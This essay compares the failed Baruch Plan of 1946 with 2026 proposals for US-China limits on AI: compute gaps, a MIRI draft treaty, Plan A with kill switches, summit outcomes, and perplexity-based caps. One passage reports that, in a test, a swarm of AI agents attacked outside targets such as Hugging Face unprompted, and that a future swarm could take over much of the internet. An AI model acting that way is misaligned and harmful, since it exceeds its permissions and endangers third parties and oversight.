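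How well the comparison holds depends on how AI develops. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concluded that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and accessible, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model.

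### Is the American lead like the atomic monopoly?

The Inner Mongolian site, Huawei's Horinger campus, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI found that it had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That makes Colossus 2 about 14 times as large, or between 8 and 31 times given the uncertainty in their estimate of Horinger's size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

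Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the difference between the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in total AI compute at about nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap in models is smaller still. Wang thinks the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead of the leading Chinese ones.

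The United States has a large lead in AI but no monopoly. The Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946, whereas China already trains and sells powerful AI. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is closer to the ratio of American to Soviet warheads in 1963, when the United States had about seven times as many and the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The resemblance is encouraging only if a seventh of the compute protects China as well as a seventh of the warheads protected the Soviet Union. Parrack gives a reason to doubt this. As AI improves, more compute means more artificial researchers, more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. If he is right, a gap in chips will become more threatening with time, unlike the gap in warheads, which mattered less once both sides had plenty.

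The lead also depends partly on American policy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and they attribute much of its difficulty to American export controls. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Export controls have so far had more effect than Groves's uranium purchases did. They also give Washington a concession it could offer in instalments, although it could not easily take back chips already sold.

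The two ways of measuring the lead could divide American officials as the rival forecasts did in 1945. An official who compares models sees a lead of less than a year and has good reason to trade it while it lasts, as Bush and Conant had. One who compares chips may expect the lead to last for many years and see no hurry, as Groves did. Both measures may be accurate, so better intelligence would not settle the argument this time.

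### Two detailed proposals

Most people who cite the Baruch Plan in the debate about AI only draw general lessons from it. Two recent proposals are detailed enough to compare with the plan itself. One is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation. The other is Plan A, the scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*.

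| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | No national atomic weapons | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| **Who runs the dangerous facilities** | An international authority | Their owners, under monitoring | Companies, under their own governments |
| **First steps** | A survey of the world's uranium | Confidence-building and transparency | Both countries establish control of their chips |
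| **Inspectors** | International staff | Coalition inspectors, along with national intelligence agencies | Auditors sent by the other side |
| **Response to cheating** | Penalties that no veto could block | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Destruction of chips made since the agreement |

MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI's *Summary*). The draft would therefore forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training that took between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored building. An undeclared data centre would therefore be a violation in itself,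 much as an undeclared mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme.

Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms would undermine these limits. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and they would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The Atomic Development Authority would also have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. But it would have hired the nuclear scientists to continue their work, while this draft would make AI researchers stop theirs, including many who now work for private companies.

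Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so neither could be outvoted at the start. That removes one Soviet objection to Baruch's plan. The draft would begin with transparency measures and build up to the full limits as political support grew. The limits would therefore arrive late, and the draft warns that waiting lets more chips spread to places where nobody is watching them.

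Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead. But the agreement might preserve that lead in one respect, because countries could keep using the models they had already trained, and the United States has most of the chips to run them. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether this was the locked-in advantage that Boudreaux and colleagues warned about.

The weakest part of the draft is how little time it would allow for a response. The consultants of 1946 hoped for a year or more of warning if a country seized an atomic plant. Scher and his co-authors admit that a country which left the agreement and kept its chips might be able to attempt superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and his co-authors rejected this to preserve the useful applications of AI.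 Like the consultants, they rely on verification and the will to enforce.

Under Plan A, countries would keep developing AI, but the aim is for them to do it slowly and in the open. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They move their chips into licensed data centres and send auditors to each other's sites, while other auditors watch the chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident about at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. The monitoring technology does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare.

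The two governments would also publish what their training centres were doing and let companies in several countries catch up. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had added since the agreement began, for instance with kill switches the rival controlled, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and there would be no Authority.

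The kill switches are an ingenious answer to the problem of who goes first. Baruch's stages would have let the United States collect Soviet secrets and then leave the agreement with its bombs. Under Plan A, a country that left would lose the chips it had gained. But the switches cannot erase knowledge. Suppose the United States starts with 900 units of compute and China with 100, and Chinese algorithms are half as efficient (an invented figure), making the effective ratio 18 to 1. The two countries publish their methods, build more chips and then fall out. Destroying the new chips returns them to 900 and 100 units, but China now has the better algorithms, so the ratio is 9 to 1. The United States could not take back that half of its concession, just as the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it revealed about its uranium.

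Friedman thinks Plan A avoids the hardest part of the bargain. It attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Baruch faced a similar choice and chose terms the Senate would support. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so it does not have to show that both governments would agree, but it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

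Another critic, in a commentary also titled *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and hold it hostage, but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. Unlike the Soviet Union in the UNAEC, China would not face a hostile majority. But somebody would still have to decide whether a disputed training run broke the rules, and a government that disagreed with the decision could respond only by destroying its rival's chips and losing its own.

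## How can one tell whether a chance for an AI agreement has been missed?

People proposed many ways of restraining AI in 2026, and governments adopted very few of them. That does not by itself mean that anyone missed a chance, because a proposal can fail when no version of it would have suited the other side. The arguments about 1946 come down to five questions, which also apply to AI:

1. Would both sides have preferred some available agreement to none?
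2. Did the people with the power to decide want one, judging by their conduct and private papers instead of their speeches?
3. Could each side have checked on the other at a risk it could bear?
4. Was the obstacle somebody's choice, or a condition that would have outlasted the people involved?
5. Could the chance return?

### How long the answers took for 1946

| Question | What helped to answer it | How long that took | What could stand in for it now |
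|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to both** | Stalin's cables to Molotov, which answer it only in part | 74 years, until Holloway's essay of 2020 | Specific terms, with fallbacks, tried out in private |
| **What leaders wanted** | Wallace's letter to Truman, then other American papers, then Soviet ones | Eight weeks, 26 years and 48 years | Costly steps that only a government wanting a deal would take |
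| **Checking** | The bomb scientists' correction about denaturing, and much later Coe and Vaynman's model | 12 days and 73 years | Trial inspections at a few sites |
| **Choice or condition** | Stalin's death, and his successors' refusal of inspection from the air | Seven and nine years | Demands that survive a concession or a change of officials |
| **Return of the chance** | The agreements of 1957, 1963 and 1968 | 11 to 22 years | A list of the steps that nobody could undo |

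The 26 years are counted to Wu's study for Congress, and the 48 years to Holloway's book on the Soviet project. A policymaker in 1946 could have used only the evidence that arrived within weeks. The public learned from Wallace's letter that a member of Truman's cabinet thought the American terms one-sided. The scientists' correction removed a false hope about reactor fuel, but neither it nor the letter showed what Stalin would accept.

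There is barely anything even in the cables about what Stalin would have conceded. A government can learn a rival's terms more quickly by proposing some of its own and seeing how the rival responds. Truman could have sent an envoy to Moscow in September 1945 with two or three versions of Stimson's idea. Stalin might have bluffed, but bluffing with a specific counter-offer is riskier than bluffing in a speech, because the other side might accept the offer.

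A government's conduct can be hard to interpret. Groves's uranium purchases and Stalin's reactor could have been insurance in case the talks failed, or signs that neither man meant to agree. Better evidence would be a step that a government would gain little from unless it wanted a deal. If Truman had stopped assembling bombs during the talks, as Bush and Groves suggested, Stalin would have had some evidence of this kind. An AI equivalent would be a government letting a rival's inspectors into one of its data centres before any treaty required it.

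The fourth question is easier to answer after the people change or one side gives way. Baruch chose to attack the veto, and another delegate could have dropped the point. Soviet secrecy outlived Stalin, so it was closer to a lasting condition. On the fifth question, the chance to prevent a nuclear arms race never came back, though several chances to limit one followed.

### What people offered in 2026, and what followed

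The early calls for restraint came mostly from people who build AI. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. On the same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

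A week later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that during a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

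His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with some help from governments because parts of such coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026).

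World leaders took up the subject at the UN General Assembly later that month. Aguirre (2026) summarised the week in *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

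That same day, Chinese President Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is". Trump's trade representative reported no specific new developments on AI.

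On 29 September Trump obtained a promise from American companies instead, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". OpenAI launched products the same day that were meant to make AI more independent and capable.

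Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

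Days later, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman said elsewhere that the limits could rise as safety measures improved.

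In a second essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also said that Anthropic, acting on its own, had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

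### Was a chance missed in 2026?

Washington and Beijing did make some agreements that both preferred to none: a dialogue, an incident channel and a statement about military decisions. These required neither side to give up much, and they resemble the exchange of basic science that Truman, Attlee and King offered in 1945. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the talks should stay at this level. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation or any discussion of export controls, and warn that an earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled. Their approach is the most likely to produce regular meetings, but it would not address whether either country would slow down.

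China's official list from September contains no limit on AI development, and reports from Shenzhen describe none. The nearest thing to an American offer comes from a company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for international coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", and in his first essay he promised that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Chinese officials could object that this would lock in that lead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that an earlier pause proposal by Anthropic would need leading laboratories in both countries to act under the same conditions. The analysis shows how some Chinese academics interpret the American debate but does not establish what Xi would sign.

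Trump's aims are clearer than Xi's, since his speeches and conduct in 2026 both opposed any outside limit on American AI. Xi sounded more favourable, but a wish to keep AI under human control is compatible with almost any policy. According to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), China also closed the gap with American companies over the year and began building a rival body for governing AI. Xi may have wanted rules that Beijing would help to write. He may also have wanted to look more responsible than Trump, much as Molotov had wanted an answer to the American press.

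The company heads have real power, but only over their own models. They can race while asking for limits without being hypocrites, because a company that stopped alone would lose customers without slowing its rivals. A better test of their sincerity is whether they do things that would be pointless if they did not mean what they say. Anthropic's six-week delay and its evaluators are some evidence of sincerity by that test. Karpf suspects a commercial motive, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a limit on everyone's pace benefits the leader. Both motives may be present, as they were in the American offer of 1946. OpenAI had not yet made a comparable sacrifice for its proposals, although Altman did say in September that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

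Whether anyone could check a limit on capability depends partly on the measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity would presumably forbid models that score below some value on an agreed set of texts. This would appeal to rivals who distrust each other, because an inspector could feed in the texts and record the probabilities without seeing the model's weights, its training methods or where its chips are. The measure would also capture progress from better algorithms, which a limit on chips would miss.

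Perplexity testing also has obvious weaknesses. A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, so someone would still have to monitor the data centres. Training on the test texts would lower a model's perplexity without making it more capable, so the inspectors would have to keep the texts secret. Later training that teaches a model to carry out long tasks can make it much more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity might therefore work as one check among several between companies that already admit evaluators. No foreign inspector has yet tried this or anything similar in an American or Chinese laboratory.

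Trump could reverse his refusal, and a successor could do so after January 2029. Other obstacles will last longer. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any president who agreed to slow AI would risk a crash. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, and that fear will last as long as the rivalry does. A joint limit would ease that fear only if Americans believed they could detect Chinese cheating.

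Diplomatically, the chance is likely to return soon. Truman and Stalin never met again after Potsdam, but Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and in September each said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. Developments in AI could still eliminate the chance. If Amodei's forecast is right, AI could change more between two summits than the bomb did between 1945 and 1949. A government can also limit future models much more easily than it can recall one whose weights anyone can download.

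Nobody can yet show that Washington and Beijing missed an agreement to limit AI in 2026, because there is no evidence of terms that both would have accepted. There is a better case that they missed a chance to find out whether such terms existed. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that important groups might not take pacing seriously until one of the governments named it as a priority, or at least a possibility. Neither government appears to have done so. The November exchange will be better evidence than anything the leaders said in public, particularly whether it took place on time and whether anyone there asked what the other side would want in return for a limit.

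### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat every failed proposal as a missed chance. Before Xi's visit, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement on AI, arguing that Xi had recently expressed interest in a joint effort and that "the stage is set". Someone who believed this would conclude in October that Trump had wasted a chance for a treaty. But Molotov's cooperation in Moscow in December 1945 had also sounded promising, and it committed him to very little.

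A government that makes this mistake will blame its own negotiators and keep improving its offer. It may give up something valuable in advance, such as its control over chip exports, to win over a rival that was never going to agree. The rival will also learn that it gets better terms by waiting.

The opposite mistake is to decide that every failure was inevitable, often by generalizing from a sound point about one plan. Amodei, for example, calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but the United States and China might still be able to agree to limit the speed of development. A government that decides no agreement is possible will stop seeking one and put everything into winning the race. In the 1940s, Russell and others went further and argued that the Soviet refusal justified threatening war.

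An invented example shows how a government that sees a lost chance in every failure would act differently from one that thinks failure inevitable. Suppose a country would gain 100 from an agreement, lose 1 by approaching its rival privately, and lose 30 by making a large concession in advance. If the rival is willing, either move would lead to agreement. The approach is worth making if the chance that the rival is willing is above 1 per cent, but the concession could be worthwhile only if that chance is above 30 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent should make the approach and keep the concession in reserve. The government that sees a lost chance in every failure might make both moves, and the one that thinks failure inevitable would make neither.

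The second mistake is also harder to correct. A government that concedes too much will find out when its rival takes the concession and gives nothing back, but one that never asks will get no agreement and take this as proof that it was right to expect none. American officials made a similar mistake after 1946, when they continued the talks without testing what Gromyko's June 1947 offer of inspectors was worth.

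### How much can one case support?

The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for any general rule about agreements between rivals. Suppose one theory holds that rivals can never agree to give up a decisive technology, and another that they manage it one time in five. The failure of 1946 was certain under the first theory and 80 per cent likely under the second. If the two theories seemed equally likely beforehand, the failure raises the probability of the first to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56 per cent. Ten independent failures would raise it to about 90 per cent, but there have not been ten cases like 1946.

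The many documents about the Baruch Plan help historians decide why it failed, but they describe only one attempt, by one pair of governments, soon after World War II. A general rule about missed chances would need more cases, not more documents about this one. People who write about AI also chose this case because it was dramatic, so the rule would need to draw on cases of successful restraint too, which are often duller.

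The American offer of 1946 is only one case, but it is enough to refute the claim that no leading power would ever propose giving up its most powerful weapon.

The Baruch Plan is most useful for showing how a negotiation can go wrong. The reasoning about the order of steps and the dangers of inspection can help in drafting an AI agreement because it doesn't depend on how often these problems occur. But documents from 1946 don't contain the facts about chips, models and the two governments needed to judge whether either problem would be serious for AI.
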